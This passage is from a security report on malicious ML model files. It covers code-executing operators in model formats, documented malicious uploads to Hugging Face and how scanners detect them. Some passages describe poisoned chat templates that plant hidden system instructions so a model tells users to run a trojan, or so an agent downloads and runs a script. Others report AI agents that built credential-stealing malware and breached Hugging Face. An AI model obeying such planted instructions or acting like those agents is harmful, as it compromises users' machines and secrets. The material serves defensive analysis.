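Nabeel and Starov also describe two models that fit a straight line to data while attacking the user. At inference time, one reads a private file and sends it to the attacker, and the other downloads a malicious program and saves it. The researchers had no operator that starts a program directly, so the second attack depends on the computer running the saved file later.

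The two demonstrations are weaker evidence than the list of functions. Each uses an ordinary Python function for part of its work, and TensorFlow doesn't save that function's code in the model, so the examples may not work as printed on another machine. Zhu and colleagues' attacks are a better guide to what a SavedModel can do.

Both groups propose detecting attacks by reading the graph. Ali and Case explain that Zhu and colleagues' method finds the operators an attacker could exploit and then inspects their parameters, such as file paths and network addresses. Nabeel and Starov would give the graph to a language model, which would work out what each operation can do, look for suspicious sequences, such as reading a file and then sending data, and then judge whether the ONNX model is malicious and explain why. Looking for sequences is sensible, since reading a file may be harmless by itself.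 But Nabeel and Starov don't report any detection rates, so readers can't tell from their paper how well the method works.

Ali and Case say that banning the risky operators isn't practical because harmless models and ordinary workflows depend on them. ONNX largely avoids this problem by leaving such work to the program that calls the model. For example, that program opens a photograph, converts it to a tensor and passes it to the graph, so the graph never needs access to the disk.

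### Keras Lambda layers

Keras offers a more direct way to put code in a model. A Lambda layer lets a developer use any Python function as a layer, and the saved file can contain that function's compiled code. JFrog, a software security company, explains that a malicious file could therefore run code as soon as someone loaded it, a flaw known as CVE-2024-3660. Keras's developers responded with safe mode, which blocks such layers by default. *Hacking the AI*, a blog article, reports that safe mode protected only the newer `.keras` format. When a user loaded an older `.h5` file, Keras ignored the setting without a warning and ran the code, a flaw recorded separately as CVE-2025-9905. CVE-2025-1550, the safe-mode flaw that led to Keras's allowlist of modules, affected the newer format and didn't involve a Lambda layer.

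### Why the syntax is not enough

ONNX and SavedModel files have similar syntax, and a syntax check would accept a hostile graph as readily as a harmless one. The main difference is in the code that the operator names refer to, which is part of the runtime, not the file. ONNX's safety therefore depends on its developers continuing to keep operators that can access the host system out of each new version of the operator set. It also depends on how each runtime handles external files and on which libraries the user has added.

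## What do TorchScript archives and compiled engines contain?

A TorchScript archive contains a model's weights and a program in a restricted form of Python, which PyTorch runs with its own interpreter. A compiled engine contains machine code for a particular type of processor, and some engines also contain libraries that run on the host. Neither is safe to load from an untrusted source, because TorchScript programs have been able to read and write the user's files, and NVIDIA tells developers to treat every engine for its TensorRT software as native code, which the processor executes directly.

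### The program in a TorchScript archive

A PyTorch model is normally a Python program, which makes it awkward to run inside a C++ server. PyTorch's *TorchScript* describes how a developer can convert the model to TorchScript, save it from Python, and load it in a process without Python.

TorchScript looks like Python but allows much less. A program can use most PyTorch functions, many of Python's built-in functions and the `math` module, but no other Python modules. TorchScript is also statically typed, so each variable has one type, such as a tensor or a whole number, which the compiler knows before the program runs. In ordinary Python, a variable can hold a number and later hold text.

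The saved file is a ZIP archive. PyTorch's *TorchScript serialization*, a guide for the framework's own developers from version 1.7.1, lists these parts:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| `code/` | The model's classes and functions, as readable source code |
| `.debug_pkl` files in `code/` | A map from the stored code to the author's original lines |
| `data.pkl` | The model's structure and settings, in pickle |
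| `constants.pkl` | Tensors that the code refers to by number |
| `data/` | The numbers in the model's tensors |

The ONNX graph described earlier added 1 to every number in a list if the numbers summed to more than 0, and subtracted 1 otherwise. In a TorchScript archive, the same calculation would look roughly like this:

```
def forward(self, x: Tensor) -> Tensor:
  total = torch.sum(x)
  if bool(torch.gt(total, 0)):
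    y = torch.add(x, 1)
  else:
    y = torch.sub(x, 1)
  return y
```

The first line declares that the function takes and returns a tensor. The `if` line tests whether the total is greater than 0, and PyTorch runs only one of the two branches. PyTorch's developers wanted the stored code to be readable, so PyTorch keeps the author's variable names where possible. A reviewer can read a condition like this one directly, although a large model may have thousands of lines.

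To load the archive, PyTorch reads the constants and then `data.pkl`. Whenever `data.pkl` names a class, PyTorch looks for it in the archive's `code` folder and compiles it. An ordinary pickle file can name any callable on the user's machine, but PyTorch's loader resolves the names in `data.pkl` to code in the archive. The developers deliberately kept `data.pkl` compatible with Python's own pickle module, which lacks this protection, so anyone who opens it with that module, even just to inspect it, takes the full risk of loading a pickle file.

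Some code in a TorchScript archive can run before the user gives the model any input, because a class may define its own method for restoring saved state, and the loader calls that method. Palo Alto Networks' *TorchScript Model Arbitrary Code Execution Suspected at Model Load Time* separates threats that act during loading from those that act during inference. A TorchScript archive can contain both kinds.

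### What TorchScript can reach on the host

A TorchScript program can't import Python's file or network modules, so it can affect the machine only through what PyTorch itself provides. That includes access to files, as Zhou and Song showed in August 2025 in talks at the security conferences Black Hat USA and DEF CON.

Their attack worked even with PyTorch's restricted loading setting on. Thinkst (2025), a security company that reviews new research each quarter, explains that a specially made file could contain TorchScript instructions that read and write arbitrary files. An attacker who can write files can also run commands by putting them in a file that the system will execute later.

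The danger resembles that of TensorFlow's SavedModel. In both cases the framework had built-in operations that could access the disk, so a ban on importing other Python modules didn't confine the program.

According to Thinkst, many frameworks that depend on PyTorch require a specific version, so the fix in version 2.6.0 doesn't reach their users automatically. Comparitech's *Is PyTorch's 'Safe' Loading Setting Actually Safe?* reports that researchers at Black Hat Asia 2026 again used TorchScript files against the restricted setting, this time to reach a memory-safety flaw. This is a newsletter's second-hand account, so it deserves less weight than the 2025 talk.

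The GitHub Advisory Database entry for the 2025 flaw covers only files loaded with the restricted setting. A user who loads an archive with PyTorch's dedicated TorchScript command has asked for the program in it to run. PyTorch's security policy recommends running untrusted models inside a container or a virtual machine, and distributing a model's weights separately from its Python code. TorchScript is designed to put both in one file.

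### TorchScript's replacement

PyTorch's developers deprecated TorchScript in version 2.10, released in January 2026, which means that they discourage its use and may remove it later. TorchScript's functions now display a warning, and the release notes don't guarantee that they work with Python 3.14. In the announcement of version 2.11, the developers tell users to switch to `torch.export` and also mention ExecuTorch, a system for running models on phones and other small devices. None of this affects archives that people have already published, and some programs may stay on older versions of PyTorch to keep using them.

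`torch.export` saves a computation graph instead of a program. It traces the model on example inputs and records the tensor operations. For a model that adds the sine of one tensor to the cosine of another, PyTorch's *torch.export* (2025) shows a graph of three operations: sine, cosine and addition. If a model has nested parts, the export merges their operations into one flat list.

An exported graph contains no Python, and its operations normally run in a fixed order, without branches. The `if` in the TorchScript example depends on the values in a tensor, so the export would fail unless the author rewrote it with a special conditional operator. An exported model can still have branches, but a reviewer can find them by looking for these operators or for operators that select between two results.

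By default, the graph also accepts only inputs of the same shape as the examples. In one of PyTorch's demonstrations, a model exported with 32 rows of input rejects 64 rows. Developers can mark a dimension as variable to avoid this.

A flat list of operators is easier to review than a program, but it may include custom operators, whose code the reviewer has to check separately. Loading the file is another risk. `torch.export` saves models in `.pt2` files, and *pytorch PyTorch 2.10.0 Release deserialize* (ez-lbz, March 2026) reported that PyTorch could fall back on unrestricted pickle when it loaded some of them. Such a file could run Python code during loading even if its graph contained no Python, and users had no setting to prevent the fallback.

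*CVE-2026-4538*, from the Linux distribution Debian, appears to describe the same flaw. According to that page, a working attack is public, and PyTorch's developers were told early but had not yet responded. Debian also marks its PyTorch 1.7.1 package as vulnerable, though that version dates from 2020, before the `.pt2` format existed. Its list of affected packages is therefore a poor guide to which versions have the flaw.

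### Packages from PyTorch's ahead-of-time compiler

Running a computation graph takes software that carries out each operator. PyTorch's ahead-of-time compiler, AOTInductor, translates the whole graph into native code before anyone uses the model. PyTorch's *AOTInductor* (2025) demonstrates this with a very small network that turns ten numbers into one. The process goes roughly as follows:

1. `torch.export` captures the network as a graph.
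2. AOTInductor generates C++ code that organises the calculation, and separate code for the heavy arithmetic.
3. Compilers turn the C++ code into a shared library, which is a file of machine code that other programs can load. If the model will run on a GPU, they also produce binaries for the GPU.
4. AOTInductor packs the results into a `.pt2` file.

PyTorch's *PT2 Archive Spec* (2025) describes that file as another ZIP archive. It can contain all of the following:

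| Content | Form |
|---|---|
| The model's graph | JSON |
| Weights | Raw bytes, with a JSON index |
| Constants | Raw bytes, and sometimes custom objects |
| Example inputs | A PyTorch file of the kind that uses pickle |
| The compiled calculation | A shared library, with the C++ code generated for it |
| GPU code | Compiled binaries |

A `.pt2` file can therefore contain either a plain graph or a package of native code. A single file can also combine several kinds of compiled code. PyTorch's *AOTInductor Deployment* explains how to bundle TensorRT engines with compiled PyTorch operations so that the result runs without Python.

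When a program loads a compiled package, the package's shared library becomes part of the running process and has all its privileges. The operating system can run the library's start-up code immediately, so a malicious library could do harm before the model receives any input. PyTorch's tutorial shows a single command for loading a package, with no security warning beside it, although PyTorch's general policy on untrusted models applies.

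The loader runs the library, not the generated C++ code in the archive, and a stranger who built the package could have put any source code next to the library. So neither the C++ code nor the JSON graph is evidence of what someone else's library does. Both are useful to developers who debug their own packages.

A package may also have separate compiled versions for different GPUs. PyTorch gives the example of one folder for NVIDIA's A100 and another for its H100. Testing the package on an A100 does not test the code that an H100 would run.

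### What a TensorRT engine holds

TensorRT is NVIDIA's software for running trained models quickly on its GPUs. NVIDIA's *How TensorRT Works* describes a builder that takes a network, often from an ONNX file, and compiles it for one type of GPU. For each layer, the builder times several kernels (small programs that run on the GPU) and chooses the fastest. It saves the result as an engine, also called a plan file.

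An engine contains the model's graph in compiled form, the GPU code chosen to run it, nearly all the weights, and references to plugins. A plugin is native code that adds an operation TensorRT lacks. The engine usually only refers to the plugin, so the application has to supply the library that contains it. The library is therefore a separate risk, and NVIDIA's *Security Considerations* tells developers to load only plugin libraries they built themselves or got from a trusted vendor.

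Some engines include host code in the file. By default, an engine works only with the version of TensorRT that built it, so updating TensorRT means rebuilding the engine. NVIDIA's *Advanced Topics* explains that developers have been able to build version-compatible engines since version 8.6. Such an engine normally includes a copy of the lean runtime, a smaller TensorRT library of about 40 megabytes. When an application loads the engine, TensorRT extracts this library, loads it into the application's process, and uses it to run the rest of the engine.

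Developers can also package plugin libraries inside an engine. In both cases the file supplies code that will run on the host, so the application first has to turn on a setting named `engine_host_code_allowed`:

| Type of engine | Host library in the file | Needs the setting |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | No |
| Version-compatible, by default | The lean runtime | Yes |
| Version-compatible, with the runtime left out | None; the application supplies it | No |
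| With packaged plugins | The plugins | Yes |

NVIDIA lets developers leave the runtime out of an engine mainly to save space, because an application with many models would otherwise store a copy in every engine. Leaving it out also has a security benefit, since the application's developers choose the runtime instead of taking one from the file.

### NVIDIA's advice on untrusted engines

A TensorRT engine from an untrusted source is unsafe to load even when `engine_host_code_allowed` is off. In its current guidance, NVIDIA equates loading any such engine with running untrusted native code on both the GPU and the host, and adds that "The file format has no sandbox." Even an ordinary engine contains compiled GPU code and other data that TensorRT uses to build objects inside the application's process.

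NVIDIA recommends that developers load only engines they built themselves or received through a trusted channel that verifies the sender, and never load engines from third parties, the public internet or user uploads. A company that serves several customers should build its engines on a trusted machine and send them to its servers with a signature and a check for tampering. The same advice applies to version-compatible engines, because NVIDIA intends that feature for a developer's own older engines.

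Following this advice would rule out downloading engines from strangers on a model hub. NVIDIA bases the advice on the design of the format and doesn't cite a particular attack or flaw, so the guidance isn't evidence that malicious engines are common. But it is strong evidence that users shouldn't rely on the loader for protection, because NVIDIA wrote the loader and declines to promise that it can handle a hostile file.

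Running engines from different customers on one GPU is risky even if nobody is malicious. After some GPU errors, every later GPU operation by the same process on that GPU also fails, even if the program catches the error. One faulty engine can therefore disable all the others in the process, including another customer's. NVIDIA's usual remedy is to restart the process.

For stronger separation, NVIDIA recommends running one process per customer and using MIG, a feature of some of its GPUs that divides each one into parts with separate memory and processing hardware. An error in one part doesn't spread to the others. But MIG only separates work on the GPU. If an engine ran hostile code on the host, that code would have the permissions of the process that loaded it, so the process would also need its own sandbox.

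### Llamafile

Llamafile, a project that began at Mozilla, combines llama.cpp and a model's GGUF weights into one executable file, which the user starts like any other program. The file needs no separate loader, so a malicious llamafile could do whatever a malicious program could do. Its users at least know that they are starting a program, which isn't obvious to someone who loads a `.pt2` file. Anyone who doesn't trust whoever packaged a llamafile can download the GGUF weights separately and run them with their own copy of llama.cpp.

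### Why compiled files are hard to inspect

A reviewer can list the operators in an ONNX graph and read the source code in a TorchScript archive. Compilation replaces most of this with machine instructions that no longer match the original operators one for one. For example, TensorRT can merge a convolution, a common step in image recognition, and the mathematical function applied to its result into a single GPU program, called a kernel. According to NVIDIA, the kernel can also contain the function's constants, which were previously readable. Specialists can translate machine code back into something more readable, but this is slow and may not recover the original structure.

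Tools for using compiled models give users few ways to inspect them. According to the documentation for ExTorch, a library for running PyTorch models from the programming language Elixir, compiled packages run faster than TorchScript but don't let users examine the model or extract its weights. TensorRT has a tool that describes an engine's layers, but the engine must already be loaded, and NVIDIA warns against loading it.

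Engines also work only on matching hardware and software. TensorRT compares the version recorded in an ordinary engine with its own, down to the build number, and does not load the engine if they differ. It also checks the GPU's compute capability, a number that indicates which features the GPU supports. Developers can relax these checks when they build the engine, for instance so that it runs on NVIDIA's Ampere GPUs and all later generations, but this usually makes the engine slower. Without these relaxed checks, a reviewer needs the right version of TensorRT and a suitable GPU to observe an engine in a sandbox. A model hub would need many TensorRT versions and GPUs to test every uploaded engine this way.

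Digregorio and colleagues watch for unexpected effects on the host, which doesn't require a readable file. Their method could therefore work on compiled models too, though it would not detect an engine whose only harm is giving wrong answers.

With TensorRT's default settings, a reviewer who has the source model can rarely check an engine by rebuilding it and comparing the two files. When two kernels are about equally fast, random variation in the timing can decide which one the builder picks. The kernels may add numbers in a different order or use different precision, so NVIDIA says that repeated builds typically don't produce engines with exactly the same results. A difference between two engines is therefore weak evidence of tampering.

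Developers can make a build more repeatable by saving the builder's choices in a timing cache and reusing them. This helps a company check its own engines, but it is less useful for checking someone else's engine unless they also publish the cache, the source model and the build settings.

### Rebuilding from a readable format

Users can avoid the problem by downloading a model in a readable format and compiling it themselves. If a model will run on a different type of machine from the one used for training, PyTorch already suggests saving the exported graph and compiling it on the machine that will run it. For TensorRT, a user can start from an ONNX file, check its operators and the paths to any external weights, and then build the engine.

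The main benefit of building an engine locally is that the machine code comes from the user's own compiler, so the user never receives a runtime, plugin or shared library that a stranger put in a compiled file. The user can also read the graph before building, and the engine will match the user's GPU and software version.

Building an engine from a downloaded file still carries risk because the compiler has to parse the file, and a parser bug could be as serious as one in any other loader. A sandbox is sensible for this step too. Some ONNX operators also need plugins. TensorRT's ONNX parser can list the plugin libraries a network requires, but the user has to decide whether to trust each one.

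A large model can also exhaust the computer's memory during the build. By default, TensorRT's builder may use all of a GPU's memory as working space, which NVIDIA considers almost always wrong for a production system. A service that builds engines from customers' models should set a lower limit. That limit covers only the GPU's working memory, so the service also has to restrict the build's use of main memory.

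Rebuilding also does not check what the model does. A compiler is meant to preserve the model's calculation, so it also preserves harmful behaviour in the weights or the graph, and a hidden trigger can survive compilation.

TensorRT also supports refitting, which is easy to mistake for rebuilding. A developer can distribute a small engine without most of its weights, and the user's computer fills them in from an ONNX file. That file supplies only the weights. The compiled code still comes from whoever built the engine, so NVIDIA's warning about untrusted engines applies even if the user has checked the ONNX file carefully.

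## Which malicious model files have been found?

Researchers built most of the attacks described so far to show that they were possible. But security companies have found malicious pickle files on public hubs since at least 2024. In 2026 they also found malicious Python files in repositories posing as models and, from November, GGUF files with altered templates and hidden programs. There is much less evidence of victims. The clearest evidence of harm from a model repository is that nine computers briefly mined cryptocurrency for an attacker in autumn 2026.

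### Finds from 2024 and 2025

In February 2024 JFrog counted about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* reports that PyTorch files were the most common, followed by Keras files. One PyTorch file opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker run commands on the victim's computer. The code that opened it was in the file's pickle instructions, so it ran as soon as anyone loaded the file without restricting what pickle could run.

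The person behind that file may have been a researcher. The reverse shell connected to an address on a South Korean research network, and a second account published a nearly identical model with a similar name and a warning not to download it. JFrog reasonably objects that a harmless demonstration doesn't need to connect to a real server. The company let the attacker's server connect to a decoy computer full of fake secrets, but it received no commands before the connection closed a day later.

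JFrog gives no download figures. Some users complained that another model from the second account was malicious, which JFrog takes as a sign that they were victims. This is weak evidence, because they could have complained after only inspecting the file.

It is also unclear how many of the 100 models were dangerous. JFrog says it counted only models with real, harmful payloads (the part of an attack that does the damage). But in the same article, it says that most "malicious" payloads come from researchers and bug hunters trying to show that they can run code, for example by opening the computer's calculator.

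*Models Are Codes* (2024) describes MalHug, a detection system used by the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group. MalHug found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000, or about one in 7,700. It also found nine malicious scripts for loading datasets. The attacks included reverse shells, theft of passwords and keys, and programs that collected information about the user's system.

In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described two Hugging Face repositories whose PyTorch files contained reverse shells in pickle. The uploader had packed the files so that PyTorch's ordinary loading function couldn't open them, and most users would have seen an error instead of getting infected. ReversingLabs thought the files looked like a proof of concept. It reported them on 20 January, and Hugging Face removed them within a day. ReversingLabs doesn't mention any victims.

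In *Malicious DeepSeek‑R2 PyTorch Model Discovered Hosting XMRig Miner*, Peles (2024) reported for JFrog that a fake DeepSeek-R2 model delivered a cryptominer, a program that uses the victim's computer to earn cryptocurrency. The attacker tried to profit from the popularity of the real DeepSeek-R1. The report is dated July 2024, which must be wrong because DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025. The file format was a warning sign, since DeepSeek publishes its models as safetensors and the fake was a PyTorch file.

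Attackers have imitated companies as well as models. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* lists Hugging Face repositories that posed as Facebook, Visa, SpaceX and other companies. Several of these repositories contained models with malicious code.

The security company Rapid7 found PyTorch files on Hugging Face whose pickle instructions downloaded and started a remote access trojan, a program that gives an attacker continuing control of a computer. Hugging Face was already showing a warning about the files. Two of them were only 495 bytes long, far too small for a useful model. Rapid7's report, *From .pth to p0wned*, was last updated in July 2026, but the discovery is harder to date. The report gives no download figures and names no victim.

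### Fake models in spring 2026

*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository presented as a small version of Qwen2, a Chinese language model. Its settings file listed 24 layers, which the advisory estimates would need about 300 megabytes of weights, but the only model file was 10.2 kilobytes. That file contained a pickle that opened a reverse shell when loaded.

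The repository went up on 27 March and had 108 downloads by 30 March, when the discoverer reported it and Hugging Face removed it. Hugging Face's scanners had either found no issue or not yet finished. The advisory doesn't identify a victim. The uploader made 12 changes in two days under an organisation name that included "Testing", so some of the downloads may have been the uploader's own trials. A second advisory on the same website, *Malicious ML Model Report*, describes another model. Its discoverer identified it by watching what it did when it ran, and reported it on 5 May.

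Two days later, HiddenLayer found malicious code in a repository near the top of Hugging Face's list of trending models. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the repository imitated Privacy Filter, a real OpenAI release, and copied its description almost word for word. The main difference was an instruction to run a script from the repository.

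The script printed fake training output while it fetched a program that stole saved passwords, browser cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots. It worked only on Windows and failed without an error message on Linux and macOS. HiddenLayer also found six repositories under another account, all uploaded on 24 April, with nearly the same script. Several had names that advertised GGUF models, but the harmful code was in the Python script.

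The user started the script by hand, so this attack didn't depend on a model format or a loader. HiddenLayer doesn't name a victim. Hugging Face removed the repository.

In July 2026 Hugging Face itself was breached, through a malicious dataset rather than a model. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that an attacker's AI agents uploaded the dataset and exploited flaws in the software that Hugging Face uses to process data. The agents reached some internal databases and service credentials. Hugging Face said that an autonomous AI system carried out the whole intrusion, with tens of thousands of automated actions.

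### Cryptominers in fake Qwen2 models

The security company Pluto Security uncovered a larger campaign that began in September 2026. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the findings, gives a total of 31 malicious repositories from seven Hugging Face accounts. The attackers presented them as small Qwen2 models for testing. They targeted people who run models on servers with powerful graphics cards, which are also useful for mining cryptocurrency.

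The malicious code was in Python files beside the supposed model. If the user had turned on `trust_remote_code`, the malware started before any weights loaded, and the attackers didn't need to exploit a software flaw.

The most popular repository contained no real model. Its script installed a cryptominer, disguised it as part of the Linux operating system, restarted it whenever it stopped, and removed other cryptominers. Some versions also opened a reverse shell. A later variant could escape a container, the isolated environment in which many servers run programs, and take over the server itself.

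Pluto Security discovered the first wave because the attacker had accidentally left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope deleted the linked accounts, but another 19 repositories appeared within days. When Antipov wrote about the campaign on 31 October, Hugging Face had blocked the main repository, but a copy was still available under another account.

The main repository had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, and all the repositories together had more than 32,000. Unlike most of the other reports, this one includes evidence that the malware ran on other people's machines. Pluto Security saw nine computers, probably in one cluster, start mining at the same time. They stopped after about six minutes, perhaps because an administrator noticed. The company estimates that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000. It suspects a Chinese-speaking criminal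 but hasn't identified anyone.

### A credential stealer made by an AI agent

On 24 November 2026 a new Hugging Face account published a fake version of Meta's language model Llama 3.2. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), which summarises JFrog's report of the same day, the files contained a credential-stealing program and no usable weights.

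The fake model had three ways to run code on the user's machine. Its Python files contained the stealer and would run if the user had enabled `trust_remote_code`. Two pickle files contained the same program, but PyTorch's restricted loader blocks such pickles. The chat template contained code to escape from Jinja and reach the underlying system. The Transformers library runs templates in a sandbox that stops this escape, but a server that used Jinja without a sandbox would have been exposed, as SGLang was before its fix.

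The stealer looked for passwords and access keys in the settings of running programs. It also collected the credentials that let software control a cluster of servers, and uploaded everything to the attacker's Hugging Face repository.

Fourteen seconds after publication, the stealer ran on the machine where it was made. The data it uploaded revealed an AI agent named ARTEX, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and included the agent's OpenAI key, database password and task list. JFrog concluded with high confidence that the agent had built, uploaded and tested the malware. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

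About five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a second model that contained no weights. The model seemed to target a particular system for running models, and Hugging Face displayed no warning about the model. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. JFrog found no sign that any outsider's computer had sent data, so the only machine known to have leaked secrets is the agent's own.

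### Programs and altered templates in GGUF files

Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 for the Malspark project and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. The models had 2,428 downloads by the next day. Lab studies had already demonstrated altered templates and malware hidden in model files, but Düzgün found no earlier public report of anyone combining an altered template with a program appended to the file.

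An account named Mir2k used that combination. It created 14 repositories on 22 November, and 12 of them were empty placeholders named after models that people were expecting. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) and Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, describe how the attack developed in the other two:

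1. On 22 and 24 November the account uploaded two "uncensored" language models. Each file had a Windows program of about 11 megabytes after the last tensor, where GGUF loaders don't read. The templates were still harmless.
2. On 26 November the account replaced both templates, and replaced them again about nine hours later.
3. The new templates added a hidden system message that told the model to begin every answer with a command.
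4. If the user copied that command and ran it, it would extract the program from the model file and start it.

The appended program couldn't start by itself, and the template could only produce text, so the attack depended on the user starting the program because they trusted something the model had written. Loading the file and chatting with the model did no damage.

The program was a remote access trojan that could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes, take pictures with the webcam and mine cryptocurrency while the computer was idle. Antivirus software and pickle scanners did not flag the files.

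The templates changed after publication, so anyone who compared them on 25 November with the developer's original would have found nothing wrong. The extra bytes were there from the start, and comparing the file's size with the end of its last tensor would have revealed them.

The other account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model on 21 and 22 November and aimed them at people interested in computer security. The copies had no appended program. When a user's message contained a very common phrase, the template inserted a false system instruction to download and run a script. The model could do this only if it was working as an agent with permission to run commands. The attack closely resembles the one Fogel and colleagues had tested in the lab. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so what it would have done is unknown.

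Hugging Face had disabled all five models by 28 November. Faisal found that a copy of one timdedid model was still available from the public library of Ollama, a program for running models on personal computers.

### Why a download is not a victim

Düzgün reports more than 2,400 victims in the headline but explains in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. One person may download a file several times, and automated systems download files that nobody uses.

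Most downloads of the five GGUF models probably did no harm, and neither campaign has a known victim. The two Mir2k models were downloaded 1,946 times in total. They could harm only users who downloaded the file after the templates changed on 26 November, ran it on Windows with the embedded template, and then executed the command in the reply. Anyone who downloaded a model earlier had the trojan on disk but not the text meant to start it. The timdedid models had the other 482 downloads and could cause harm only through an agent that could run commands.

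Total downloads had risen to 2,807 by 28 November. Some of the later ones may have come from researchers examining the files after the report came out.

Attackers can also fake popularity. The false Privacy Filter had about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, numbers HiddenLayer calls "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that looked automatically generated, following one of two patterns. The download count helped deceive users by moving the repository to the top of the trending list.

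A download count can also understate harm. Hugging Face's counter doesn't include copies on other sites, and a company may download a model once and run it on many servers. The nine mining computers may have been such a case. The fake Qwen2 campaign could have infected anywhere from those nine machines to many thousands.

### Where the harmful part was

The harmful part of an attack determines what the user has to do to start it. The November model that JFrog traced to an AI agent appears in three rows of this table because it used three methods:

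| Harmful part | Cases | What starts it | Evidence of a victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle instructions | JFrog's 2024 example; ReversingLabs' two repositories; Rapid7's files; the fake Qwen2 of March 2026; the AI agent's first model | Loading the file without restrictions | Users' complaints about one model in 2024 |
| Python files beside the model | Pluto Security's 31 repositories; both of the AI agent's models | Loading with `trust_remote_code` on | Nine computers, owner unknown |
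| A script for the user to run | The fake Privacy Filter and six related repositories | Following the written instructions | None named |
| Chat template | Three timdedid models; the AI agent's first model | Chatting with the model, under certain conditions | None known |
| Appended program, with an altered template | Two Mir2k models | Running the command in the model's reply | None known |
| A dataset, with no model | The breach of Hugging Face | Hugging Face's own data processing | Hugging Face |

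Choosing safetensors weights would have protected users from the pickle instructions and the appended programs, but not from the Python files or the scripts. An altered template can also accompany safetensors weights.

The early cases mostly involved pickle, while the larger campaigns of 2026 mostly involved Python files and scripts. Attackers may have adapted to PyTorch's restricted loader, but there are too few cases to be sure, and pickle attacks continued in 2026.

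Several of the repositories had no working model. The March file was about 30,000 times smaller than the model it was supposed to be, and the most downloaded repository in the mining campaign held only a script and its supporting files. A hub could find some of these fakes by comparing the size of the weights with the size that the settings file implies, whatever format the attacker used.

### What the counts can show

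The two large scans are weak evidence that malicious models have become rarer, because they searched for different things. MalHug found one in about 7,700 models in 2024, and Malspark found one in about 650,000 repositories in 2026. Malspark's tool checks chat templates and the space after the last tensor, so its total of five is almost no evidence of how common malicious pickle files or Python scripts are. Only 226,310 of the repositories it covered contained GGUF files, and the rate among those was about one in 45,000.

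The totals also use different definitions of a malicious model. JFrog's may include demonstrations that only open a calculator, while the Malspark files contained or tried to fetch programs for use on strangers' computers. Researchers also upload their own samples. JFrog had put one on Hugging Face to show that the hub's scanner would miss it, and another company's scan might have counted it as an attack. Adding up JFrog's 100 models, MalHug's 91, the 41 found with a detector named ModelShield, and Malspark's five would therefore be misleading, and the same file may appear in more than one total.

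Results also depend on when a scan runs. A one-day scan of the whole hub misses anything already removed, and Hugging Face disabled the AI agent's 13 repositories on 24 November, two days before Malspark's scan. A file that passes may also change the next day, as the Mir2k templates did. Hodgkinson's survey of GGUF templates in January 2026 found nothing malicious, which is consistent with the November finds.

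Most of those who found these files sell security products, which gives them a reason to publicise their finds and emphasise large download numbers. The finds are still credible, because several of the reports include technical details that other researchers can check, and Hugging Face removed or disabled most of the repositories. But the reported cases are weighted towards attacks that the companies' own tools can detect. They also come almost entirely from Hugging Face, so they provide little evidence about files that people share on smaller hubs, inside companies or by direct message.

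The counts are therefore good evidence that particular methods are in use, but they don't reliably show how common malicious models are or whether they are becoming more common.

### Formats without a documented attack

None of these reports describes a malicious safetensors file, ONNX model, TorchScript archive, `.pt2` package, TensorRT engine or llamafile outside research. The evidence on Keras is less clear because JFrog included Keras models in its 2024 total, but the only harmful examples it describes in detail are PyTorch files.

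For safetensors, this absence is some evidence that the format is hard to exploit, because it is so popular that attackers would have good reason to use it if they could. Its loader is also designed to reject appended data and run no code from the file. The attackers in the mining campaign could reach safetensors users more easily through the Python files next to the weights.

The lack of reported malicious files means very little for compiled engines. People rarely share TensorRT engines with strangers, since an engine normally works only with matching software and hardware, and none of the large scans is reported to have included any. The lack of reports means somewhat more for ONNX and TorchScript, but the scans described here concentrated on pickle, Keras, GGUF and Python scripts, and would probably have missed an ONNX graph that changed a model's answers without affecting the user's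 machine.

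## How much do scanners catch?

In tests, scanners flag most of the malicious pickle files already known to researchers, but they do worse on newer ones. Malicious models are so rare that nearly all alarms on a public hub are false. Most scanners also look only for harm to the user's machine, so they can miss a model whose own logic is harmful.

Two figures describe a scanner's accuracy. Recall is the share of malicious files it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless files it flags. Neither is much use alone, since a scanner could achieve perfect recall by flagging every file.

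### Four ways to scan a model

A **denylist** names functions known to be dangerous, such as those that run operating-system commands, and the scanner flags any file that imports one. ModelScan, an open-source tool from Protect AI, works mainly this way. Its developers have to anticipate every dangerous function, but according to Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner*, a complete list would have to cover virtually every Python library, which is impossible in practice.

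An **allowlist** names what a file may import, and the scanner flags everything else. Trail of Bits built one for its tool Fickling by examining 3,000 pickle files from the top Hugging Face repositories and approving the imports it judged harmless. An approved object must not run code, read or change parts of other objects, fetch further Python objects, or start another round of deserialization. An allowlist can stop new attacks, but it also flags harmless models from unusual libraries. PickleScan, the open-source scanner that Hugging Face uses for pickle files, combines both kinds of list.

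Scanners that use lists check a function by its name, but harmless models and attacks sometimes use the same function. A scanner that uses **emulation** works through a file's instructions as the pickle machine would, but records the risky steps instead of running them. It can then check what the file does with each function.

**Observation** means loading the model in an isolated environment and recording what it does to the machine. This can work for any format, but it reveals only what happens during the trial. The other three methods are static, meaning the scanner doesn't run the file's code.

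A static scanner also has to read the format. This table is based on Ali and Case's descriptions and test results. It includes ModelAudit, another static scanner. "In part" means a tool could read some files of that type but not others.

| Format | PickleScan | ModelScan | Fickling | ModelAudit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pickle | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
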